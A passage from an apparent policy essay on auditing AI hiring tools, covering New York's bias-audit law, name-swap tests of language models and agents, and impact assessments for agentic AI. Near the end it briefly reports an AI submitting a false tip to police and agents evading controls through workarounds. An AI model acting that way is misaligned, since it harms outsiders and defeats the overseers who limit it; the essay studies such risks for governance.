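The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

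The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Some companies may have had more than one. The department had taken the 32 names from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had made of companies with published audits, so the problems were among employers that had at least tried to comply. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

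The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and more use of the city's technical experts. According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law's section on enforcement doesn't require a complaint before a case can go to court.

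Enforcement may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies to expect tougher investigations by a department with more money and staff and a new research division. It advised them to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

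### What would still be wrong if the city enforced the law

More inspectors would fix the misrouted calls and the missed violations. They would do much less about null compliance, because the Council and the department chose to let employers interpret the law's scope. They would also do much less about the lack of a pass mark or any standard for test data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law puts all its duties on employers, most of whom lease their software and can't show an auditor how it works. The city could change most of this without changing the impact ratio. For example, it could decide which tools are covered and require employers to register an audit before using a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues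 recommend.

The city also introduced some of the measure's faults itself. Under the 1978 Guidelines, employers count the people they actually selected, so the calculation doesn't use a median. New York also requires no test beyond the ratio, so a tool that scored people at random would tend to do well if enough people applied.

The scoring template itself has fewer faults, but they are harder to fix. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor must know each applicant's group, have enough people in every group, and have a clear point at which some people advance and others don't. The ratio also leaves out anyone who never applied. The city's guidance exempts software that employers use to search CV databases or invite applications, so an employer could publish an excellent ratio for an applicant pool that its own software had already narrowed.

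For a scoring system, the ratio would still give applicants and regulators a reasonable first indication of whether a tool needs investigating, if it were calculated from good data and the employer's real cut-off. Few employers in New York have published such an audit, so the city's experience doesn't show that the method fails.

### The case for the law

New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, and it is fair to judge the law partly by what existed before. By November 2024, at least eleven firms had done these audits, and the public could read 116 of them. Researchers know about the random test data and the missing demographic information only because the law made employers publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data and code, along with ten recommendations for other lawmakers, such as a central collection of audits and a ban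 on overwriting old ones. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) offer other cities and states lessons from their work at the audit firm Eticas.

That argument supports the law well as an experiment, but less well as protection for applicants. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to see.

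The new industry also has an interest in keeping the audit as it is. Eticas built software that adapts its broader method for testing bias to the city's requirements. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits, and their article on the Comptroller's findings ends by inviting employers to get in touch about one. These are the set-up costs and expectations that Pierson describes.

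## Bias audits applied to language models and agents

New York's auditors struggled even with software that produced a score or a shortlist. An employer can now have a language model rank the CVs, or give the whole search to an agent, as the warehouse firm did. Researchers have tried to audit both for bias, mostly with methods that predate both.

### What an evaluator of a scoring system can assume

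Wang and colleagues describe a good evaluation of a scoring system as targeted, well-scoped and reproducible. It has an obvious thing to measure, inputs with known limits and results that a second evaluator can repeat. Policymakers came to expect all three properties because scoring systems made them possible.

A language model that only ranks CVs still has much of what a bias audit relies on. The employer sets a target by asking the model whom to interview. But nobody trained the model on which past hires worked out, so the evaluator has no known outcomes unless the employer collected some. The inputs are all CVs, but a CV is free text, and a college or a club can reveal an applicant's race even without the name. The evaluator can get roughly repeatable results by fixing the model version, the instructions and the randomness setting.

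The warehouse agent has far fewer of the features that a bias audit relies on. Its goal is to fill the job, but it produces no single output that an evaluator can compare with that goal. Applicants can send it anything, and its own actions change what it receives next. For example, an applicant asked for a forklift certificate on Monday may reply on Tuesday or give up. A second evaluator who starts the agent on the same mailbox a week later is running a different test. Testing the underlying model doesn't solve this, because the agent's behaviour also depends on how the firm sets it up.

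### Swapping the names on CVs

Labour economists already had a test that needs no score or formula. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, and reported in 2004 that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Because the tester chooses the names, this kind of paired test avoids the missing data that spoiled many New York audits. Nobody has to know who deserved the job either, since identical CVs ought to get the same answer.

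In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real job postings, told each model to act as a hiring manager, and asked it to decide yes or no on a phone interview for one candidate at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, chose to interview only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Economists found a similar gap when they sent about 83,000 applications to large American employers.

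None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for running many tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

One model is weak evidence about a generation, but the study shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. A vendor could have reversed the bias in its product just by upgrading the model.

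Most of these differences would have passed the four-fifths rule. If a model advances 50% of White-named candidates and 48% of Black-named ones, the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold. A paired test is more sensitive because the CVs differ only in name, but it detects only reactions to the name. A model that marks down every career break would score the paired CVs the same and may still reject far more women than men. Auditors need selection rates for real applicants to find that disparity.

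### Adding details about the employer

Many name-swap tests use very bare instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether the results of such tests hold in conditions closer to a real workplace. They varied the names on 111 information technology CVs and always included one of four warnings against discrimination. With nothing else in the instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less. They then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

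Every bias that appeared favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but it persisted after they removed that language. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

An 11-point gap in interview rates can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how high the rates are. Rates of 51% and 40% give a ratio of 0.78, which fails, while 91% and 80% give 0.88, which passes. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because the models are well out of date and most of the instructions lacked a detailed job description.

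The finding about method should remain true for longer. An audit that finds no bias in a model is weak evidence that the same model will be unbiased when it is given an employer's own instructions.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a remedy. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that track race and sex and shifted them to a neutral midpoint, which brought every gap below 2.5 points. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model doesn't have.

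### When the verdict depends on the question

A language model can estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation for the same applicant, so an auditor may find bias in one output and not in another, whereas a scoring system has only one output to check. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them older, on 2,484 CVs. Each CV had twelve versions, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. The lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. The written recommendations used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women.

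However, the CVs differed in more than names, with adjectives such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same wording, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap where they had a detectable effect. Most of the difference in the recommendations came from the adjectives. Still, Relins and Birks had concluded that nobody can break bias down by group when the output is free text, and counting adjectives is a crude way of doing it.

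Audit results also depend on the format of the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

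Random variation can also look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) caught this mistake in their first draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had measured the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups, found it 2.4 times as large as the difference between two runs on the same input, and called the result substantial disparity. But six numbers usually spread wider than two. The average gap between two dice is 1.9, while the average gap between the highest and lowest of six dice is 4.1. For normally distributed scores with no bias, the average six-group spread is 2.25 times the average two-run difference, which explains nearly all of their result. An auditor who looks for the lowest of many impact ratios runs a similar risk of mistaking chance for bias.

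After fixing the error, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by four models about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. In 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, the groups' scores differed more consistently than chance would explain. All four were in hiring, and White male names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. One combination had an impact ratio of 0.77, which is below four-fifths. Each group had 24 profiles tested twice, so this ratio reflected a difference of seven decisions out of 48.

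Each decision was a single answer from a model, and no agent carried anything out, despite the benchmark's name. One version let the model ask for more information before deciding, much as the warehouse agent asked for a forklift certificate. In hiring, the main model asked for more information for 8% to 17% of applicants, depending on the group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Testing a process instead of an answer

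*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026), by a different pair from the fourteen-model study, tested something closer to a working agent. It compared one-step screening by a model with an exchange between two agents, one arguing from the applicant's CV and the other questioning it for the employer. With GPT-5.5, Gao and Jiang set the cut-offs so that both methods passed the same number of borderline applications over three runs. One-step screening passed 43 applications in all three runs and the two-agent method passed 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups.

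The two-agent method passed 28 of the 191 borderline applications in some runs but not in others. Gao and Jiang didn't test for bias, but an auditor who compared only pass rates would have seen no difference between the methods, even though the methods often chose different applicants.

An auditor can recover some repeatability by holding the agent's surroundings fixed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, software for doing this. The researcher controls the agent's instructions, tools and stored memories, changes one at a time, and gets a record of everything the agent received and did. Hagar tested six models with five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every search returned the same ten articles, and only a short memory about the user varied. Ten repetitions of each combination made 3,000 runs.

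A memory that the user liked a particular publisher raised the share of answers that cited that publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of articles containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6 points on average. Most of that increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's three models never cited them.

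Hagar warns that commercial products may behave differently, and the experiment did not involve hiring. The method would still suit the warehouse agent. An auditor could fill a test mailbox with invented applications, swap the names between runs, and count how often each name gets a reply, a request for documents or an interview.

Getting enough data would be harder than with single answers. Applicants compete for 12 interviews, so changing one name can affect everyone else, and few matched pairs will have different results in any one run. If an auditor found 12 such pairs, with 9 favouring the White-named version and 3 the Black-named one, the test that Gao and colleagues used would give (|9 − 3| − 1)²/(9 + 3), or 2.1, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same test gives 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose pairs split 953 to 443.

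Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias outside the areas that audit laws cover. They took everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey and had GPT-5.4 write a two-option scenario for each activity. Then they compared the choices of agents playing people of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters in each group. They collected 506 cases with a statistically significant difference. In one, a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did.

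The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues searched for differences and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if none appeared. Chance alone probably doesn't explain most of the cases, because four attempts at a 5% significance level would produce false alarms for at most about 19% of the 804 combinations they tried, or roughly 150. A more serious problem is that a language model also wrote the characters' backgrounds and personalities, so the characters aren't matched pairs. The agents were also playing members of a group, whereas a hiring agent judges such people.

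In the second half of the study, Alexander and colleagues showed 500 people pairs of these cases and asked which deserved an AI-bias review first, collecting 8,010 choices. People gave larger gaps higher priority only for political views, not for race or gender. They cared more about high stakes and about cases where every character in a group made the same choice. An impact ratio measures only the size of the gap. But having people vote on which cases to review first would be a poor substitute, since they agreed with each other only 53% of the time on repeated comparisons and sometimes dismissed a difference because it matched their own stereotypes.

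### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that better experiments can't solve the underlying problem. They examine fairness measures designed for single-use systems with structured data and explain why each fails for a general-purpose model. A lender can leave sex out of its formula, but a language model learned from text full of references to sex, race and nationality, and can often infer these traits from how someone writes. A search engine can divide visitors fairly among websites, but that standard no longer makes sense if a model answers the question itself and sends visitors to none of them.

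Comparisons between groups are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Equal error rates, which ProPublica looked for in COMPAS, only make sense for a particular population, such as defendants in one county, and a general-purpose model has no such population. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on. Removing information to make one use fair can also damage another, since a model should ignore sex when it assesses a loan, but a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy.

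Their last objection is that "fairness does not compose", meaning that a system made of fair parts can be unfair. Suppose two screening tools each pass half the men and half the women, so each has a perfect impact ratio of 1. An employer interviews only people who pass both. If the tools pass the same men but opposite halves of the women, half the men get interviews and no women do.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive their claims mathematically and that someone may invent a measure suited to general-purpose models. They also haven't worked out how far a model could partly satisfy the existing measures, and they recommend evaluating models in specific contexts. Hiring audits remain largely feasible under their argument, which is mostly against certifying a model for every use at once. The warehouse firm has one use and a countable set of applicants. The problem of composition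 remains, because the firm's agent works in a series of steps.

### Four stages that each pass

Suppose the firm uses its agent for a year of hiring in an area where 10,000 men and 10,000 women could do the work. At each stage, women get through at nine-tenths of the men's rate:

| | Men | Women | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See the advert | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
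| Get a reply to a question and apply | 4,000 | 3,240 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pass the document check | 2,000 | 1,458 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Get an interview | 600 | 394 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

If each of four stages has a ratio of 0.9, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and fails. The ratios can be multiplied no matter how the stages are related, as long as the auditor calculates each stage's rates among the people who got through the previous stage.

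The result depends on where the auditor starts counting. The 1978 federal Guidelines cover the whole selection process, but only for people who applied. Counted from there, only the document check and the interview remain, and the ratio is 0.9², or 0.81, which passes. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study based on interviews with recruiters, divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. New York's audits deal mainly with screening, so they too would miss the women who never saw the advert.

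A stricter rule for each stage wouldn't help much. For the overall ratio to reach 0.8, each of four equal stages needs a ratio of about 0.95, and each of ten needs about 0.98. If half the men pass a stage, an auditor would need more than 30,000 people of each sex to detect a ratio of 0.98 reliably. The auditor can find the combined disparity with far fewer people by comparing who entered the process with who came out.

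The overall figure can also hide problems. If women do badly at the document check and unusually well at the interview stage, the two results may cancel out in the total, but the women rejected at the document check have still lost their chance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes an audit of a public employment system by Galdón-Clavell, which found that overall parity between men and women could mask disparities by age and salary level. An auditor therefore needs counts for the whole process and for each stage.

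### What carries over to agents

Paired testing carries over well to language models and agents, probably because economists designed it for human recruiters, who also don't publish a formula for their decisions. It works on anything that receives applications and responds to them. Testing single answers can be cheap. Morla and colleagues put the cost of running their benchmark at less than ten dollars per model. Testing a whole hiring agent would cost more, since each run may involve hundreds of emails and the auditor needs many runs.

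Records of outcomes carry over too. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes being able to audit a system from being able to explain it. An auditor needs traceable data, decisions and logs, and can do a lot with them even if nobody understands the model. An agent's log could show when it answered each applicant and which documents it requested, which is more than most managers record. But the log won't show the race or sex of people who didn't state it, so the gaps in New York's data would remain. The firm would also need the advertising sites' figures to learn who saw the advert.

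A single yearly impact ratio for one tool is poorly suited to an agent, because the agent may do the work of several tools and the firm can change its behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions or switching to a newer model. It would make more sense to repeat the paired tests after each important change and to keep the impact ratio but calculate it for the whole process over the year.

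Researchers are already building the old measure, the impact ratio, into new tests. Morla and colleagues based their hiring test on the 1978 Guidelines and Local Law 144 and report an impact ratio for every combination they analysed. If auditors and vendors settle on the same format, the measure could become harder to replace. This isn't yet a good example of harmful path dependence, though, because the alternative is still untested. None of these experiments followed a hiring agent from the advert to the interview while varying the applicants' names.

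## Impact assessments for systems with no fixed use

An organisation does an impact assessment before it uses a system, which is earlier than a bias audit. The assessment records what the system is for, whom it will affect, what could go wrong and which safeguards the organisation will add. This timing suits an agent, because the warehouse firm made its most important choices when it connected the mailbox and typed the instructions. But the firm also has to predict what the agent will do, which is difficult.

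### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessments come from environmental law, not credit scoring. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a major project would affect the "quality of the human environment" before they go ahead. Governments later adapted the idea to privacy, human rights and policing. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version for software that helps public agencies make decisions.

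In the proposed impact assessment process, an agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system, so the public can see what the definition leaves out. It then describes the purpose and reach of each system, assesses how it could harm different communities, plans safeguards and explains how outside researchers will get access. The public can then comment, and anyone who thinks the assessment is inadequate can challenge it before an oversight body or in court. The agency completes the process before it commits to the system and repeats it on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

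Reisman and colleagues wrote that an official who runs a spell-checker on meeting notes shouldn't have to assess the spell-checker, but that too narrow a definition would miss software that assigns children to schools. They suggested that each agency tailor the definition to its own work, so that an education department would cover tools that evaluate teachers. In 2018 spell-checkers and teacher-rating systems were separate products. Today an official can use the same assistant for both, so an agency can begin a serious use without buying anything new.

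An environmental statement covers one project, with a clear point for assessment before construction starts. Scoring systems happened to fit that pattern, because a department buys or builds each one for a particular decision and then switches it on. The assumption of a single project with a clear start is the part of the method that fits agents worst, and it is therefore older than the rules for scoring systems.

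### Who has to write one

Governments have since adopted several versions of the duty, which cover very different organisations:

| Rule | Who has to assess | Would it cover the warehouse firm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision | No |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | Probably, in Europe |
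| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | No |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Businesses that use AI in consequential decisions | Probably, but the law never took effect |

In a GDPR impact assessment, an organisation explains what it will do with personal data and why, whether that is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Reisman and colleagues note that organisations don't share these assessments with the public and that the GDPR has no built-in review by outside researchers.

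Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The deployer describes how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. It then notifies the regulator of the results. The description has to follow the system's intended purpose, so any difficulty in defining that purpose also affects the assessment. Private employers are usually exempt, although the Act treats hiring as high-risk. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, calls for ways to challenge the results, regulators who can step in before harm occurs, and money for public participation.

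The White House budget office's April 2025 memo treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for "decisions or actions" with significant effects on people. Because the memo covers actions, it is easier to apply to agents than most of the decision-based laws. But an agency still has to begin with an intended purpose and an expected benefit. It must also examine the data, potential impacts and costs, get an independent review and have an official accept the risk.

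Colorado's legislators dropped the requirement for yearly impact assessments when they rewrote the state's AI law in 2026. They probably wanted to reduce the burden on business, given the lawsuit and the governor's reservations. Agents are unlikely to be the reason, because legislators also stopped requiring the assessments for CV-ranking software.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

The most detailed form is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Officials complete it when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use, then publish the final result. They must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

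The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the sections on impact and data account for 107 of them. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system in Level I (little impact), up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV (very high impact). Some requirements become stricter at higher levels, including those on peer review and human involvement.

A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The deduction moves a system with 95 risk points from 56%, which is Level III, to 48%, which is Level II. Only 10 of the 77 safeguard points are for consultation. A department could earn none of those and still qualify for the deduction, because the other 67 points are 87% of the total.

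The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Suppose a department gives a CV-ranking tool 95 points and then replaces it with an agent. Nobody can predict what personal information applicants will email to the agent or how long the agent's effects will last, so officials choose the lowest options, which lowers the score by 15 points to 80 out of 169, or 47%. This puts the agent in Level II, so the department has fewer duties even though it knows less about its system. The government could fix this by changing one sentence so that an unknown answer gets the highest score.

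### What the published assessments reveal

Canada's directive dates from 2019, but it has produced few assessments. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, in The Conversation, put the number at 18 in 2024. There were 22 by August of that year, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Nearly half came from the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024).

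The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems in 42 institutions. The gap between 22 and 400 doesn't prove that departments ignored the rule, because the register includes early research projects. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also explains that the duty covers only AI involved in administrative decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences*, by Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), found that 86% of the 409 registered systems were for internal use. It also found that the register gives little information about staff discretion, training or uncertainty, which an outsider would need to judge whether a tool influences decisions.

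One of the assessed systems sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment and a peer review of the system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, while applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. They also suffered from long waits and uncertainty, which the assessment didn't adequately capture. Reddit users may be unusually frustrated, and some of the delays may have nothing to do with the software. Still, if the department had asked applicants what worried them, it would probably have heard about the waits.

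Some answers in impact assessments give little detail. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises employment insurance cases includes a question about how officials will confine the system to the needs they have identified. This is a very good question to ask about an agent. The answer begins by stressing strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines, which restates the duty without describing a limit.

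Private companies have had similar trouble. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, of the first risk assessments under the country's online safety law. The review found that many providers left out important information about governance and didn't clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, by Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, draws on 107 assessments they carried out with staff at a large online company and describes a lack of standardisation across the industry. Large companies can produce many assessments, but outsiders will struggle to compare them.

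It is hard to tell how often an assessment has stopped a project. Canadian departments publish the final version shortly before a system goes into use, so a project that officials abandoned at the design stage may leave no public record. Publicity has had an effect. Reisman and colleagues describe how New Orleans let a contract with the data company Palantir expire after journalists revealed a secret predictive policing system. They think an assessment might have led the city to reject the system earlier, but nobody had done one.

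A regulator can at least make a company assess a product properly. Britain's Information Commissioner took action against Snap in October 2023 over its data protection assessment of My AI, a general-purpose chatbot. The Commissioner closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had examined the risks more thoroughly.

### An assistant for pay cases

Canada has also published assessments of AI assistants, including one for an assistant meant to help clear the federal government's backlog of pay cases. The assistant is quite close to an agent as Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, describes it. Its listed capabilities include generating content, automating workflows, recommending courses of action and "in some cases" triggering specific actions.

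The assistant has a raw risk score of 54 and a final score of 46, so the department evidently received the 15% deduction. It falls into Level II, which requires a review by at least one qualified expert and publication of the review or a plain-language summary.

The department published the first version in April 2024, when it began testing with synthetic data, and the second in August, when it moved to real data, according to the Government of Canada. The risk score didn't change, and the safeguards score rose from 37 to 38. That may be correct, because the form covers the system the department plans to run, not the current test. But a reader who looked only at the scores would hardly notice that the assistant had started working with real employees' pay records.

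The assessment is manageable because the assistant has only one use. The same is true of the department's later Compensation Virtual Assistant, which Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* describes as a search tool that checks pay advisers' questions against approved policies and generates answers. Officials can name the users, the records and the likely mistakes of both assistants. They would have much more trouble doing this for a general agent that staff could use however they chose.

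### Filling in the form for the warehouse agent

Suppose the warehouse firm had to answer the main questions, first for software that ranks CVs and then for its agent:

| Question | CV-ranking software | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is it for? | Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs | Filling one job this week, perhaps planning shifts next week |
| Whom does it affect? | Everyone who applies | Applicants, people who never saw the advert, people who gave up after an answer about shifts, and anyone whose emails are in the mailbox |
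| What data does it use? | CVs | Whatever people send and whatever it finds on the web |
| Who is accountable? | The hiring manager | The hiring manager |
| What can it access? | The applicant files | The mailbox, calendar, applicant files and web |
| How can the firm stop it? | Switch off the ranking | Cut off its access to those accounts |

The first three answers about the agent, which cover its purpose, people and data, may be out of date within days. The purpose is the easiest to keep current, because the firm could write a new assessment before giving the agent a different kind of task. The answers about people and data are harder, since they can change during a single task without any action by the firm.

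The firm decides the last three answers itself instead of predicting them, so they stay the same until it changes them. But they don't fully address the risk. For example, cutting off the agent's access doesn't help an applicant who received a discouraging email two days earlier.

### Assessing what the agent may do

Most governance systems start by identifying risks and designing safeguards. Reed and colleagues argue that this becomes largely "informed guesswork" when nobody can foresee an agent's steps. They conclude that the firm must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do, as well as plan to review its decisions afterwards. Reviewers also need to see the agent's logs while it is running and may need the power to suspend it.

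Their argument points towards a new assessment form, though they don't propose one. The firm would list every permission the agent has, ask what harm each could do, and remove or limit the ones that aren't worth the risk. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2026, comes close to this. It tells departments to document which data an agent can reach, which tools it can use and which actions it can take. By default, agents should only be able to read and draft, and a person should confirm any action that changes something, unless the impact is low and the action is trivially reversible. Each agent needs a named owner, a log it can't alter and an off switch outside its control.

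For the warehouse agent, the firm could set up a mailbox that receives only job applications, so that the agent never sees an employee's sick note. It could limit adverts to an approved list of sites. It could also make the software send any request for documents to every applicant or to none. That would have prevented the unequal demand for a forklift certificate, even if nobody at the firm had anticipated it.

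Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police is an even better case for this approach. Hardly anyone assessing an evaluation would have predicted a tip about an unsolved murder, but an assessor could have identified the risk by asking whether the model could submit forms on outside websites.

Other writers have tried to grade permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, based on what an organisation authorises rather than what the agent can do. At the lowest level, a mistake affects a single request, and the requester can correct it. The two highest levels need much stronger justification. Reversibility matters too, so an agent that saves changes to version-controlled code is less worrying than one that controls a chemical process. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two scales, one for how independently an agent works and one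 for what it can reach and do. Two scales seem more useful here, because having a manager approve every email makes an agent less independent but doesn't reduce the number of files it can read.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds the right to make inferences to the usual rights over data, tools and actions. The warehouse agent may need to read a CV, but it doesn't need to estimate the applicant's age from the graduation date. Limits on inference would be the hardest of the four to enforce, because a firm can block a website more easily than it can stop a language model from inferring age from a date.

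### What a list of permissions misses

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read confidential files and email strangers can leak the files. Five permissions make 10 pairs to check and twenty make 190, not counting combinations of three or more.

A permitted action can also have side effects. In one of the Canadian guide's case studies, an agent drafts replies to the public and routes their cases. In some ticketing systems those steps automatically close the case, so people get incomplete service even though nobody intended the agent to close it. The guide's remedy is to block status changes, pause the agent if it attempts one, and test beforehand that staff can reopen cases. The department would still have to predict how its ticketing software behaves, but that is much easier than predicting what the agent will do.

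Agents may also get around their limits. Reed and colleagues warn that training can reward strategies for evading controls, and most of the incidents Anthropic reported involved a workaround. A firm assessing an agent therefore has to test whether the limits hold. Giving the agent an account that can't email anyone else is a much stronger limit than writing "do not contact anyone else" in its instructions.

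Most importantly for the rejected applicant, an agent allowed to choose 12 people from 200 can discriminate without exceeding its permissions. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, but doesn't mention a new model. The name-swap tests on hiring models showed that an upgrade can reverse the direction of a bias while every permission stays the same. Permissions would therefore be a poor replacement for the bias audit, and the firm needs both.

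### The paperwork objection

Some critics doubt that any new form would help much. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that assessors and institutions construct "impacts" to measure and manage harm, and that these can differ greatly from the harm people experience. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that keeps a face recognition system's accuracy gap between young Black women and older white men below 10%. The company can meet that target without learning anything about the distress or lost income of people whom the system repeatedly misidentifies. The waiting that visa applicants described, which had nothing to do with agents, is a similar case.

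The objection also applies to permissions, since the number of accounts an agent can open is an even less direct measure of harm than an accuracy gap. A firm could produce a long, tidy list of permissions without ever speaking to an applicant. Companies also have a reason to avoid careful monitoring because, as Reed and colleagues point out, it creates evidence that a regulator can use against them.

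Reisman and colleagues warned in 2018 that assessments could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They proposed letting the public challenge a bad assessment, and CECU wants the same for Article 27. Without such a right, people who fill in the form risk little by answering vaguely.

Permissions have one practical advantage here, which is that an inspector can verify them. If a firm writes that its agent can read one mailbox and post on four websites, the inspector can log in and check, whereas nobody can show that a department's statement is false when it says it will confine a system by adhering to the guidelines.

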